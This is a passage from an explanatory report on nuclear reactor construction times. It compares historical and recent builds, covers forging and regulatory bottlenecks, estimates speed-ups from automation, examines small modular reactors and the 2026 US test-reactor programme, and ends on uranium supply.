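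Hot tests repeat the exercise at operating temperature, still without fuel. The coolant pumps gradually heat the water by churning it. According to World Nuclear News' *Hot testing of first San'ao unit completed*, the tests check that the coolant circuits and safety systems work as designed. Operators cannot speed up the heating and cooling much, because thick steel develops damaging stresses if one side is far hotter than the other.

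Once the regulator agrees, operators load the fuel. At Taipingling 1 in southern China, they began loading 177 fuel assemblies on 24 December 2025. The reactor reached first criticality on 3 February 2026 and was connected to the grid ten days later, according to World Nuclear News' *First Taipingling unit enters commercial operation*. The time from the start of fuel loading to first electricity was 51 days, compared with 42 at Zhangzhou 2.

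The reactor then climbs to full power in steps, with tests at each level. Kursk II-1 in Russia joined the grid on 31 December 2025 at 240 megawatts, about a fifth of its capacity. World Nuclear News' *First Kursk II unit connected to the grid* reported a plan to raise output to 35–40% of capacity and then, over a longer period, to 100%. The reactor entered commercial operation on 1 May 2026. Flamanville 3 in France, the first reactor of its kind in the country, took a year to go from grid connection to full power.

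The longest waits at this stage often come between tests. Taipingling 1 completed its hot tests in September 2024 but received its operating licence only 15 months later. San'ao 1 completed its hot tests in June 2025 and began loading fuel early the following January. Workers spend some of that time opening and inspecting equipment and fixing problems the tests revealed. But other reactors of the same Hualong One design have been connected to the grid about seven months after hot testing began, so a 15-month wait cannot be physically necessary.

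### The record

Over the history of nuclear power, reactors have taken six to eight years to build on average, and some have taken only three to five (Ritchie, *How long does it take to build a nuclear reactor?*). Japan, South Korea and China have the shortest average build times. The table compares individual reactors.

| Reactor | Country | Construction time |
|---|---|---|
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | Japan | 39 months (1992–1996) |
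| Shin-Kori 1 | South Korea | 50 months (2006–2010) |
| Zhangzhou 2 | China | 62 months (2020–2025) |
| Kursk II-1 | Russia | 92 months (2018–2025) |
| Vogtle 3 | United States | 121 months (2013–2023) |
| Rajasthan 7 | India | 163 months (2011–2025) |
| Flamanville 3 | France | 204 months (2007–2024) |
| Hinkley Point C 1 | United Kingdom | about 8 years so far (since 2018) |

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 is a 1.3 GWe boiling water reactor. It makes steam in the reactor vessel, so its builders had no steam generators to install. They assembled large modules on the ground and lifted them through the open top of the reactor building with a very large crane. The project is the clearest evidence that people using 1990s equipment could build a full-sized reactor in little more than three years.

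Construction speed depends a lot on continuous practice. The World Nuclear Association links Zhangzhou 2's short construction time to a programme that builds standard designs in series. Europe also built reactors faster when it built more of them. ENR's *Energy Market Analysis* cites a median construction time of seven years and two months for European plants of the 1970s and 1980s, against 17 years for Flamanville 3. Hinkley Point C uses the same French design as Flamanville 3, and its first reactor is unlikely to generate electricity before about 2030.

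Reactor construction often runs late. *The World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2025* (Schneider, Hazemann et al., 2025), an annual review often critical of the industry, lists 63 reactors under construction in mid-2025. Between 22 and 26 of them were behind schedule, and in at least six of the eleven countries where reactors were being built, every project was late. Four new reactors joined the grid in 2025, according to a January 2026 update to the report, although 13 were expected at the start of the year.

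The World Nuclear Association counts three. Both lists include one reactor in India and one in Russia, but Schneider and colleagues count two in China where the association counts one. The extra reactor is very probably the second CAP1400 at Shidaowan, an enlarged version of the CAP1000. Wagner added a note to his survey that this unit was already running, but that the operator's secrecy had kept it out of the International Atomic Energy Agency's reactor database, on which the association relies. The capacities also fit. Schneider and colleagues give 2.5 GW for the two Chinese reactors, and subtracting Zhangzhou 2 leaves 1.4 GW, the net capacity listed for the first CAP1400 in the World Nuclear Association's *Shidaowan 1A*. The association says the date of first concrete for that earlier unit could be wrong by up to a year, so construction times can be uncertain in China, the country that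 builds reactors fastest.

The two organisations also disagree about the capacity of the world's fleet. Schneider and colleagues put it at 369 GW rather than 400 GW, mainly because they leave out reactors in long-term outage, most of them in Japan.

### A large reactor in a year: Hanford B

The B Reactor, a large reactor at Hanford in Washington State, took much less time to build than any in the table. The American chemical company DuPont built it to make plutonium for the atomic bomb. Crews began pouring its concrete in the autumn of 1943, and it reached criticality about a year later, on 26 September 1944. Two near-copies, the D and F reactors, started up within the next five months.

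B Reactor was a stack of graphite blocks with 2,004 aluminium tubes running through it. The tubes held slugs of natural uranium. Pumps pushed water from the Columbia River through the tubes once and back into the river. The reactor's design output was 250 megawatts of heat, less than a tenth of the heat a 1 GWe plant produces.

The Hanford reactor generated no electricity and avoided nearly everything that slows a modern project. It had no thick steel pressure vessel, because its cooling water stayed well below the temperatures a turbine needs. It also had no steam generators, turbine or containment building. It ran on natural uranium, so its fuel needed no enrichment. No outside regulator reviewed the design, and the wartime government could give the project priority over almost anything else for labour and materials. The site employed about 45,000 construction workers at its peak, though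 they were also building the other reactors, the plutonium separation plants and a town.

Soon after start-up, the chain reaction died away on its own because xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons very strongly, had built up in the fuel. As a precaution, DuPont's engineers had included about 500 more tubes than the physicists' original design called for, and loading fuel into them overcame the xenon. The reactor did not reach full power until February 1945. Without the extra tubes, a reactor built in a year might have needed major changes before it could run properly.

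Hanford shows that enough people using 1940s methods can excavate the site, pour the concrete, install the pipework and assemble a large core in about a year. It is little guide to how quickly anyone could build a high-pressure plant that generates electricity and can contain an accident. Designs without the large pressure vessel, covered in a later section, would come closer to Hanford's conditions.

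### Parts that few factories can make

The pressure vessel of a large water-cooled reactor is a steel cylinder about 12 metres tall and more than 4 metres across, with walls about 20 centimetres thick. Neutrons from the core gradually make the steel more brittle, and replacing the vessel is impractical. Manufacturers therefore build it from forged rings, which have no vertical welds, a possible line of weakness near the core.

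To make a ring for a reactor vessel, a steelworks casts an ingot under vacuum to keep out hydrogen. For the largest designs, the ingot can weigh 500 tonnes or more. A press squeezes the hot steel into shape, which closes pores and makes the metal more uniform. The largest rings need a press with a force of about 14,000 tonnes, and perhaps ten such presses exist, most of them in China, Japan and South Korea. The forged steel then goes through heat treatment, machining, lining with stainless steel, welding and repeated inspection. According to Wagner, manufacturing a reactor vessel takes two years. If buyers also have to wait for a manufacturing slot, they order earlier, often before the first concrete is poured.

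The output of reactor forgings has followed demand. In 2008 Japan Steel Works, then the main supplier for the largest vessels, could make forgings for about four reactors a year and was preparing to double that. Builders started 11 reactors in 2025, so the world's forges must now be able to make roughly 11 sets of forgings a year, and probably somewhat more.

Exponential growth would quickly use up any spare capacity. An industry that doubles its fleet every year and takes a year to build each reactor must start 1.4 new reactors annually for each one in operation. For a fleet the size of today's, about 400 reactors, that means over 550 vessels a year, or 50 times the number of construction starts in 2025. If each reactor took five years to build, the figure would be nearly 9,000. An automated industry could build more presses, which are very large but need no exotic materials. It would have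 to build them, along with the furnaces, lathes and cranes around them, before it needed the vessels.

Other parts present different problems:

- Steam generators: each one in an AP1000 contains about 10,000 thin alloy tubes, and every tube has to pass through a precisely drilled forged plate and seal against it.
- Coolant pumps: the AP1000 uses sealed pumps that are meant to run for decades without maintenance. Faults that appeared in testing contributed to long delays at the first Chinese AP1000s.
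- Turbine rotors: reactor steam is cooler and wetter than steam from a coal boiler, so the turbines are larger. Some manufacturers forge a rotor from a single ingot as heavy as those for a vessel, while others weld it together from smaller pieces.

The welded rotor shows that part of the bottleneck comes from design choices. New suppliers can also enter the market. Nuclear Engineering International cites a report in China's *People's Daily* that the CAP1400 project broke monopolies in several materials and equipment technologies. The article lists pumps, pressure vessels and steam generators among the key equipment. With a human workforce, China went from importing many such parts to making them within about two decades.

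Manufacturers of nuclear-grade parts also have to prove how they made them. Construction codes require them to trace each batch of metal, qualify each welding procedure and cut test samples from the forgings. These rules add time, but they catch faults. In 2015 the French regulator announced that parts of the steel in Flamanville 3's vessel head and bottom contained too much carbon, which makes steel less tough. The following year, irregular quality records were found at the forge that had made the parts. In 2017, after a long series of tests, the regulator accepted the vessel but required the operator to replace the head. Machines that automatically recorded every temperature and pressing force could provide better evidence at lower cost, but they would not make the steel more uniform.

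Welding the rings together may become much faster. Conventional arc welding fills a deep groove with many thin layers of metal, and the work stops for heating and inspection. An electron beam in a vacuum can fuse the whole thickness in one pass with no added metal. In 2024 the British company Sheffield Forgemasters used this method to complete four welds in less than 24 hours on a full-size demonstration vessel for a small reactor. The company said this work normally takes about a year. The vessel was only 3 metres across, but its walls were 200 millimetres thick, as thick as those of many large reactors. Casting, forging and heat treatment would still take months.

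### Delays that physics sets and delays that people set

Physical processes such as concrete curing take much less time than construction schedules suggest. Engineers usually specify concrete's strength at 28 days, but crews can often continue building on it within days. Very thick pours need more care because setting concrete gives off heat and can crack as it cools. Builders could pour the walls of a containment in months if the steel bars, openings and pipes were always ready on time. Thick welds need preheating, slow cooling and inspection, but welders can work on several at once. Pressure tests, hot tests and the climb to full power take weeks or a few months. Along the critical path, these physical minimums probably add up to about a year for a conventional large reactor.

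The rest comes from how the work is organised. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed analysis of this, and covers five decades of American costs. It measures cost rather than construction time, and the two tend to rise together but not in fixed proportion.

They first compared 107 plants by overnight cost, which excludes interest, as if each plant had been built in one night. Cost per unit of capacity rose 115% with each doubling of total American capacity. Newer designs might have cost more because they were more complex, so they looked separately at the four standard designs that had each passed 8 GWe of total capacity. Costs rose in all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

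They then split the cost of one standard type of plant into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the increase. These costs cover engineering offices, supervisors, temporary buildings and other support, rather than the materials, labour and equipment that go into the plant itself. A 1988 government database listed several interrelated causes: a growing number of safety rules, designers' reactions to them, changes to drawings during construction, rework and low morale.

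Work on site slowed as well. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel workers installed per hour fell by 40%, and the amount of concrete by 50%. According to interviews, skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked materials or tools, had too little room or were waiting for another crew. At Vogtle and at VC Summer, an abandoned project in South Carolina, workers took three to four times as long to install steel as industry guidelines assumed, and eight to thirteen times as long to install concrete. Prefabricated modules did not restore the lost productivity, possibly because of skills gaps and extra quality checks.

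Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated how much safety regulation contributed to the rising cost of the containment building, which more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the increase to direct interference with construction for safety reasons, such as on-site inspection, another 30% or so to research and redesign, and the rest mostly to declining performance on site. These shares are rough. They also find that 80% of the increase came after 1987, and that a redesign that made the steel shell five times thicker caused 70% of that later increase. The thicker shell alone would then account for more than half of the total increase, well over the 30% or so attributed to research and redesign. The direct containment costs they modelled were also only 3–4% of the plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987.

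Regulation can add work to a reactor project by forcing design changes. EDF, which owns Hinkley Point C, says that British rules required 7,000 changes to the French design, which added 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. Each change also required new drawings and checks. EDF reports that building the identical second reactor has gone 20–30% faster than the first, so repetition helps when the design stays the same.

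Some delays have little to do with engineering. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*, owners in earlier American projects sometimes changed the contracts midway, and newly involved firms needed time to learn their jobs. Sanctions on Russia have slowed payments for its reactor projects abroad. At Rooppur, employees of a local construction company went on strike in the spring of 2025, and at least 18 engineers later lost their jobs. An autonomous industry would have no strikes or contracts of this kind, but late parts, bad drawings and machines getting in each other's way could still delay construction.

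### Robots on site and AI in the licensing office

Eash-Gates and colleagues also modelled building the containment with automatic placing of concrete and its moulds, and better planning for the steel bars. This would cut the cost by 34% from its 2017 level, mostly through faster concrete work, and the automation equipment would make up only about 6% of the remaining cost. The containment would still cost 30% more than in 1976, because the newer design uses so much more material. They considered 3D printing of steel too immature for reactor structures, because too little was known about how printed metal would behave under nuclear conditions.

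The scenario assumes equipment available around 2020 and human crews for much of the work. General-purpose robots that could thread cables, fit pipes and tie steel bars would change more of the schedule. Builders already use specialised machines, including automatic welders for the main coolant pipes. In 2025 Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and its partners used large 3D-printed moulds to cast concrete shielding for the nearby Hermes demonstration reactor. The moulds are useful for awkward shapes, but people still designed the job, placed the steel and poured the concrete.

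The Chinese reactors completed in 2026 show no sudden drop in construction time. San'ao 1 reached commercial operation 64 months after its first concrete, according to World Nuclear News' *First unit at San'ao enters commercial operation*. Changjiang 3 took 64 months to reach the grid and Taipingling 1 took 74. Construction of all three started between 2019 and 2021, so these times don't show how quickly reactors could be built with the robots of 2026.

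AI has moved into planning and paperwork sooner. In June 2025 Westinghouse, which designed the AP1000, and Google Cloud announced a trial in which AI generated and arranged the detailed work packages for building one. Better sequencing would address the waiting and overcrowding that, according to the American interviews, took up so many working hours. A month later Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory announced a tool that assembles engineering and safety documents for licence applications, and people then check them. Any large reactor begun since then is still years from supplying the grid, so its construction time cannot yet show whether such tools help.

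Writing and reading documents faster shortens licensing only if those tasks cause the delay. An American executive order of May 2025 directed the regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months; Vogtle's application took nearly four years. AI could help reviewers meet such a deadline by finding inconsistencies and repeating calculations, but it cannot supply missing evidence about how a new alloy ages or how a new cooling system behaves. For the thousandth copy of a proven design, nearly all the evidence would already exist, so reviewers could concentrate on the site. Even then, approving the reactor within days would be a political decision.

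### An estimate for automated construction

Building and installation at Zhangzhou 2 took 55 months, and testing and start-up took seven. As a simple estimate, if automation made building and installation k times faster and left testing and start-up unchanged, construction would take 55/k + 7 months.

| Assumption | Construction time |
|---|---|
| Building and installation twice as fast | 35 months |
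| Three times as fast | 25 months |
| Five times as fast, with testing cut to four months | 15 months |

It seems cautious to assume that robots would double construction speed. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 took only 39 months to build with human crews, and robots could work around the clock without shift changes. Tripling the speed would require machines to do most of the pipe and cable work while the structure was still going up. There seems to be room for this, because workers in the American surveys were productive for a quarter of their hours and could in principle have done four times as much. China's crews are probably much better organised already, so the same gain may not be possible there. A fivefold increase in speed would need robots working in parallel throughout the building, modules that fit the first time and inspection that keeps pace with the work.

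An automated industry that builds a familiar large design in series would therefore probably take two to three years per reactor, with about 15 months as an optimistic limit. Building one in well under a year would probably require a different kind of reactor, either one that arrives mostly complete from a factory or one that operates at low pressure. The estimate assumes that sites, licences and parts are ready when the builders need them. It also assumes robots as dexterous as skilled pipefitters and electricians, which makes it much less certain than the figures for concrete or welding.

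With a six-week energy payback time and a tenth of output reinvested, the fleet would double in 1.6 years if construction took three years, 1.4 years if it took two, and 1.2 years at the 15-month limit. At such rates, forges would have to start vessels far in advance. If a reactor took two years to build and needed its vessel about seven months after the first concrete, and a forge still took two years to make that vessel, the forge would have to start nearly three and a half years before the reactor reached the grid. By then, the fleet would be more than five times as large as when the forge began.

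## Small reactors made in factories

Large reactors take years to build mainly because crews have to assemble them inside a building that is still under construction. Small modular reactors (SMRs), which produce up to about 300 MWe each, and microreactors, which produce up to a few tens of megawatts, are meant to move most of that work into factories. Their supporters say a factory making many identical units, each needing only modest work on site, could cut both the time and the cost of nuclear construction. A self-expanding industry could then multiply reactors much as it multiplies solar panels, by adding production lines.

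Robots are also better suited to factories than to building sites. Automating the construction of a large reactor would take robots as dexterous as pipefitters, working in cramped rooms that change from week to week. On a production line, each part arrives in the same position every time, and car factories have used robots to weld under those conditions for decades. Smaller pressure vessels also need smaller forgings, so making them doesn't require one of the ten or so largest presses in the world.

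### Scale against learning

Small reactors start with a cost disadvantage. Engineers often assume that the total cost of an industrial plant rises with its size to the power 0.6, so a plant ten times as large costs only about four times as much. For a reactor of size S, this gives

cost per kilowatt ∝ S^0.6/S = S^(−0.4)

A 100 MWe reactor is a tenth the size of a 1,000 MWe one, so each kilowatt of capacity costs about 2.5 times as much (10^0.4).

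Repetition works in the other direction. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time the total number produced doubles. At a learning rate of 10%, n doublings multiply the cost by 0.9^n. Closing a gap of 2.5 takes 8.7 doublings, or about 430 units. At 20%, it takes 4.1 doublings, or about 17 units. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Size of unit | Cost per kilowatt, relative to 1,000 MWe | Units needed at 10% learning | Units needed at 20% learning |
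|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MWe | 1.6 | 24 | 5 |
| 100 MWe | 2.5 | 430 | 17 |
| 10 MWe | 6.3 | 180,000 | 300 |
| 1 MWe | 16 | 78 million | 5,300 |

These figures assume that the large reactor never gets cheaper. Suppose instead that both kinds learn at the same rate L, and that an industry builds the same total capacity K of each. Cost falls with the number of units to the power −b, where b = −log₂(1 − L). A capacity of K takes K/S units, so the latest unit's cost per kilowatt is proportional to

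S^(−0.4) × (K/S)^(−b) = K^(−b) × S^(b − 0.4)

Small units are cheaper only if b is greater than 0.4, which means a learning rate above 24%. Below that rate, small reactors remain more expensive no matter how many of both sizes are built. The exponent of 0.6 is uncertain. At 0.7, near the top of the range usually quoted for reactors, a 100 MWe unit costs twice as much per kilowatt as a large one, and the required learning rate falls to 19%.

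Measured learning rates for nuclear power are much lower. In a 2015 review of electricity technologies, Edward Rubin and colleagues found estimates for nuclear plants ranging from negative, meaning that costs rise with experience, to 6%. The average estimates were 12% for onshore wind and 23% for solar panels. The American plants that Eash-Gates and colleagues analysed had a strongly negative rate.

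Those nuclear figures come from large plants built mostly on site. The cost of reactors made on a production line might fall more like that of solar panels as more are built, but no one has yet made enough identical small power reactors to find out.

### What free labour would change

Some of the cost advantage of large reactors comes from work that each reactor needs whatever its size, such as licensing, guarding the site and staffing the control room. Free labour would remove much of that advantage. Several physical effects would remain:

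- Shielding: the thickness needed to stop radiation depends only weakly on a reactor's power, so a small reactor needs more shielding per kilowatt.
- Neutron leakage: a small core has more surface for its volume and loses more neutrons through it. Many small designs compensate with HALEU, uranium enriched to between 5% and 20% uranium-235.
- Turbines: small turbines lose a larger share of their steam or gas through the gaps around the blades, so they usually turn less of the heat into electricity.

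The pressure vessel is an exception. At a given pressure, its walls must thicken in proportion to its diameter, so a vessel of any size needs about the same amount of steel per cubic metre of enclosed space.

Free labour would also change how costs fall with experience. In 1936, the engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed per aircraft fell by about 20% with each doubling of output. Once one robot had learned a skill, the others could copy it, so an automated factory might make much of that gain almost at once. After that, costs would fall mainly through better designs, less scrap and faster machines.

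For an industry that pays no wages, a reactor's mass is a rough guide to the resources needed to build it. The American company Radiant has designed a helium-cooled microreactor called Kaleidos, which produces about 1 MWe and fits in a shipping container. According to Joule Post's *DOE Clears Radiant's 1 MW Kaleidos Microreactor for Startup at Idaho Lab* (2026), it weighs roughly 70 tons, runs for five years between refuellings and should last 20 years. A thousand of them would match the output of a large reactor and weigh about 70,000 tonnes. That is nearly twice the weight of the metal in an older pressurized water reactor, though they would avoid most of its concrete.

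At the World Nuclear Association's figure of 60 gigajoules per tonne of metal, making the thousand units would take about 4.2 petajoules, or eight weeks of their output, compared with six weeks for the large reactor. This estimate is crude because it treats graphite and shielding as ordinary metal and leaves out the fuel, the factory and the site. It suggests the small units would take about a third more energy to make than the large reactor, while the 0.6 rule predicts they would cost 16 times as much.

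With a tenth of output reinvested, a fleet of these microreactors would double in 1.2 years if each took three months to make and install. A fleet of large reactors would double as fast if each took 15 months to build, the optimistic limit for automated construction. If each microreactor took a year, the fleet would double in 1.4 years, no faster than a fleet of large reactors that took two years each. Factories would therefore have to produce microreactors very quickly for their fleet to grow faster than one of large reactors built with well-automated construction.

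### The small reactors built so far

Recent small power reactors have taken about as long to build as large ones, or longer.

| Project | Capacity | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Akademik Lomonosov, Russia | 2 × 35 MWe, on a barge | Construction began in 2007; first power to the grid in December 2019 |
| HTR-PM, China | 210 MWe from two reactors | First concrete in December 2012; grid connection in December 2021; commercial operation in December 2023 |
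| Linglong One, China | 125 MWe | First concrete in July 2021; planned construction time of 58 months |
| NuScale plant for a group of Utah utilities | 6 × 77 MWe | Cancelled in November 2023, before construction |
| BWRX-300 at Darlington, Canada | 4 × 300 MWe | Construction licence in April 2025; first unit due around 2030 |

The *Akademik Lomonosov* came from a shipyard, which is a kind of factory. Its builders originally expected to finish in about three years, but the project changed shipyards early on and took more than 12. Even the planned schedule for Linglong One is only four months shorter than the time it took to build Zhangzhou 2, which has about nine times the capacity.

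NuScale's reactors were to be built at Idaho National Laboratory and supply electricity to towns in several western states. The estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, or about $20,000 per kilowatt. The blog Live in the Future notes that the expected electricity price rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. Too few towns signed up, and the partners cancelled the project.

Darlington's owner expects later reactors to cost less than the first. The budget for all four is C$20.9 billion, including C$6.1 billion for the first and C$1.6 billion for works that all four will share. That leaves about C$4.4 billion for each of the other three, 28% less than for the first. A learning rate of roughly 20% would produce that reduction. The budget is a forecast, however, and the first unit will still cost about C$20,000 per kilowatt, excluding the shared works.

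Other small projects are under way on conventional building sites. Richards (2026) reports in *US Nuclear Energy Project Tracker Update May 2026* that nuclear construction has begun on Kairos Power's Hermes 2 in Tennessee and TerraPower's Natrium reactor in Wyoming.

None of these projects has tested series production, since each is a single plant or the start of a series. Military programmes come closer, because shipyards have built several hundred small reactors for submarines and surface ships, but most of the costs are secret. In 1960 the US Army shipped a 2 MWe reactor in packages to Camp Century, a base under the Greenland ice, and crews assembled it in about 11 weeks. Prefabrication can clearly shorten site work, though this reactor ran for less than three years.

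### Earlier reactor factories

The idea of a reactor production line dates from the 1970s, when its promoters applied it to large reactors. In 1972 Westinghouse, which made reactors, and Tenneco, which owned a shipyard, founded Offshore Power Systems to build floating plants of about 1,150 MWe in Jacksonville, Florida. A New Jersey utility ordered the first ones. Electricity demand grew more slowly after oil prices rose in 1973, and the utility cancelled its order in 1978. In 1982 American regulators licensed the company to manufacture eight plants, but by then it had no buyers, and it never built any.

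The Soviet Union got further with Atommash, a factory in Volgodonsk in southern Russia meant to make the main equipment for eight 1 GWe reactors a year. It produced its first reactor vessel in the early 1980s, but in 1983 the ground subsided and damaged the buildings. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Soviet Union cut back its reactor programme, and Atommash never came close to its planned output.

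Both factories needed steady orders to pay for their equipment, and both lost those orders. An autonomously growing industry would supply its own orders for as long as it kept choosing fission. Its problem would be keeping up with them, because it would have to reproduce the factories as fast as the reactors.

### The American pilot programme

The newest attempt began in May 2025, when an executive order directed the US Department of Energy to get at least three test reactors to criticality by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th anniversary. The department would authorise the tests itself, so they did not need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates commercial reactors. In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects from ten companies, and in March 2026 it added a successor programme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad.

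Four reactors met the deadline, and a fifth followed in August.

| Reactor | Early milestone | First criticality |
|---|---|---|
| Antares Mark-0, Idaho | Began machining the core on 12 January 2026 | 4 June 2026 |
| Valar Ward 250, Utah | Broke ground on 17 September 2025 | 18 June 2026 |
| Deployable Energy Unity, Idaho | Joined the Launch Pad on 27 April 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
| Aalo Critical Test Reactor, Idaho | Broke ground in late August 2025 | 4 July 2026 |
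| Oklo Groves, Texas | Selected in August 2025 | Early August 2026 |

Antares and Deployable Energy tested their reactors at Idaho National Laboratory, and neither reported breaking ground. Antares went from concept to criticality in less than 12 months, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for US microreactor under DOE programme* (2026). Antares' chief executive credited decades of government work on the fuel and the company's own speed. Deployable Energy's reactor, Unity, completed the required three criticalities, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for third US reactor ahead of 4 July deadline* (2026). The Department of Energy (2026) counts Unity's test among the June criticalities, but the trade press dates it to 1 July.

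Ward 250 was the first reactor built outside a national laboratory under the department's authorisation. Valar made its components in California, and in February three military cargo planes flew them to Utah. The company had already spent months testing a full-scale prototype without nuclear fuel, so much of the development came before the nine months from groundbreaking to criticality.

Aalo says its reactor took less than eight months from groundbreaking to criticality. ExchangeMonitor's *Aalo becomes 4th test reactor to reach criticality by July 4* (2026) dates the groundbreaking to late August 2025, which would make the total just over ten months. Aalo may be counting from a later start on the test reactor's own building, since its planned power reactor, Aalo-X, shares the site.

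The fifth reactor, Groves, is a low-power machine that will help Oklo prepare to make isotopes for medicine and industry. It was not designed to generate electricity. Other projects were much further behind. World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026) reports that in August another participant, Deep Fission, had just passed the first step of approval for a reactor it wants to place a mile underground.

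### Criticality without power

The four reactors that met the deadline did so with zero-power tests, in which the chain reaction sustains itself but produces almost no heat. Such a test shows whether the core behaves as calculated and whether the control rods work, but not whether the cooling system can carry away the heat of full-power operation or whether the fuel and metal will last. *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality* (Patel, 2026) quotes the director of Idaho National Laboratory as saying that the Mark-0 result was neither electricity generation nor full-power operation.

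Reaching zero-power criticality does not have to take long. Chicago Pile-1, the world's first artificial reactor, reached it in December 1942, about two weeks after its builders began stacking the graphite.

Valar went further than the other companies. On 1 July, at a live event, it ran Ward 250 at 37% of full power and used the heat to power a desktop computer. Nuclear Engineering International gives the output as about 100 kilowatts of electricity, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Startup activates nuclear microreactor live on stage*, Valar's founder called it thermal power. Thermal power fits the design better, because Molinelli (2026), in *Race against the clock for US Small Modular Nuclear Reactors*, gives a peak of 250 kilowatts of heat, and 37% of that is about 93 kilowatts.

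Ward 250's electrical output must have been far smaller than its heat output, because it used a thermoelectric generator, which makes current directly from a temperature difference and typically converts only around 5% of the heat. Valar's planned commercial unit would produce 5 megawatts of electricity from a core producing 12–15 megawatts of heat, at least 120 times the heat in the demonstration. It would also need a gas turbine or a steam system, which the test reactor does not have.

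By early December 2026, none of the new American microreactors had completed a sustained run at full power. Radiant is the closest to attempting one, with its Kaleidos reactor. The Department of Energy authorised the reactor's startup on 4 December, and the next step is to load the fuel. Radiant plans to raise the power in stages and then run the reactor at full power for at least 150 hours without operators intervening. Antares and Aalo both plan to produce electricity in 2027. In October, the department was still reviewing Antares's electricity-producing reactor (Patel, 2026, *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1*). Westinghouse's eVinci microreactor completed zero-power tests in Nevada in August.

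### What was quick and what had to wait

The reactors were built and started quickly. Antares went from machining its graphite core to criticality in under five months. World Nuclear News' *Oklo cleared to start up test reactor* (2026) reports that Oklo received permission in late July to start Groves. The reactor reached criticality about two weeks later.

Fuel production had to start earlier. BWX Technologies began making Antares's fuel in October 2025, three months before Antares machined the core. It had already made similar fuel for a military reactor, and the enriched uranium came from government scrap. Aalo used uranium with lower enrichment, which commercial suppliers handle routinely. According to Nuclear News' *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026), Aalo announced its fuel fabrication contracts in March, four months before criticality. The speed of the test programme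 therefore depended partly on existing material and fuel plants.

Approval took much of the remaining time. The Department of Energy approved Valar's final safety analysis on 23 April and Aalo's on 30 April, according to POWER Magazine's *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical*. Each reactor then took eight or nine weeks to pass a readiness review, load fuel and reach criticality.

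Kaleidos took longer. In February, Radiant expected to start it in the summer (*First-ever full-power test approval paves way for summer 2026 start up*, 2026). The first fuel had reached Idaho by July. The department approved the safety analysis only in late October, then spent more than three weeks checking the equipment, procedures and staff before it authorised startup. Some of the delay may have come from Radiant's own preparations. A full-power test also needs a stronger safety case than a zero-power one, because a core that has run at power keeps producing heat after shutdown.

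The companies still need NRC licences to sell their reactors commercially. The commission took more than a decade to license NuScale's design, which uses familiar water cooling. When Valar announced $1 billion in new funding this summer, it had not publicly applied for a commercial licence and was taking part in a lawsuit against the commission. Valar had earlier planned a test reactor in the Philippines to avoid American licensing, according to Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics breaks ground in Utah* (2025). The pilot programme has shown that a government can approve small tests within months if it wants to, but no one has yet shown that a government can approve a commercial microreactor that quickly.

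### From prototypes to production lines

Several companies are building or planning factories before they have run a reactor at full power. Radiant is spending over $100 million on a plant near Los Angeles that will assemble several reactors at once, and plans to invest $280 million in a second site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee (World Nuclear News, *Radiant expands facilities to support microreactor deployment*, 2026). The Oak Ridge site is due to start fuelling reactors in 2027, and the first deliveries are planned for 2028. Customers include the US Army, which wants 15 units by 2030, and the data centre company Equinix, which has an agreement for 20.

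The Army's agreement gives a first idea of the price. It is worth up to $750 million, according to Joule Post, or $50 million for each 1 MWe reactor. That is $50,000 per kilowatt, about three times the cost of Vogtle 3 and 4, though the sum may also pay for fuel, operation and other services. The 0.6 rule predicts that each kilowatt would cost 16 times as much as at Vogtle, so the rule seems to break down for units this small.

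Aalo is moving into a million-square-foot factory, where it plans to make 10 MWe reactors and group them into 50 MWe plants. It has ordered the turbine for its first power reactor from Baker Hughes. An industry with full closure would also need a turbine factory.

Factory production does not remove all the site work either. Workers poured over 4,000 cubic yards (about 3,000 cubic metres) of concrete for Ward 250 and the fuel plant beside it, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Valar's Ward 250 achieves criticality*. If every 5 MWe unit needed that much, a gigawatt would take 600,000 cubic metres, eight times as much as the older large reactor. Valar hopes to avoid this by placing hundreds of reactors on one site, where they could share buildings and a fuel plant.

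The planned output is small by the standards of the power industry. Radiant has said it wants to make 50 reactors a year at Oak Ridge, each producing 1 MWe. If each reactor lasts 20 years, the factory could sustain a fleet of at most 1,000, or 1 GWe. Valar says it eventually wants to make several reactors a week. Three a week, at 5 MWe each, would add about 0.8 GWe a year, which is less than the capacity of one large reactor.

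To double today's 400 GWe world fleet in one year, factories would have to make 400,000 reactors the size of Kaleidos, weighing about 28 million tonnes in total. That is 8,000 times Radiant's planned output, but manufacturing on that scale is physically possible, since the world's carmakers already produce more than 100 million tonnes of vehicles a year. Each reactor would also need a core of enriched uranium before it could start.

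## Finding and mining enough uranium

A 1 GWe reactor needs about 356 tonnes of mined uranium for its first core, then about 195 tonnes for each year it runs. Those are small amounts by the standards of the mining industry, but if the world's reactor fleet doubled every year from today's 400 GWe, it would use all the uranium that geologists have identified in about five years. Mines also take far longer to open than such growth would allow.

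### Finding a deposit

Uranium is about as common as tin or zinc. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Supply of Uranium*, the Earth's continental crust averages 2.8 parts per million (ppm), very poor Namibian ore contains about 100 ppm, and the richest Canadian ore contains 200,000 ppm, or 20%. Groundwater that carries oxygen dissolves uranium from ordinary rock and deposits it where the oxygen runs out. Geologists have identified at least 14 types of uranium deposit.

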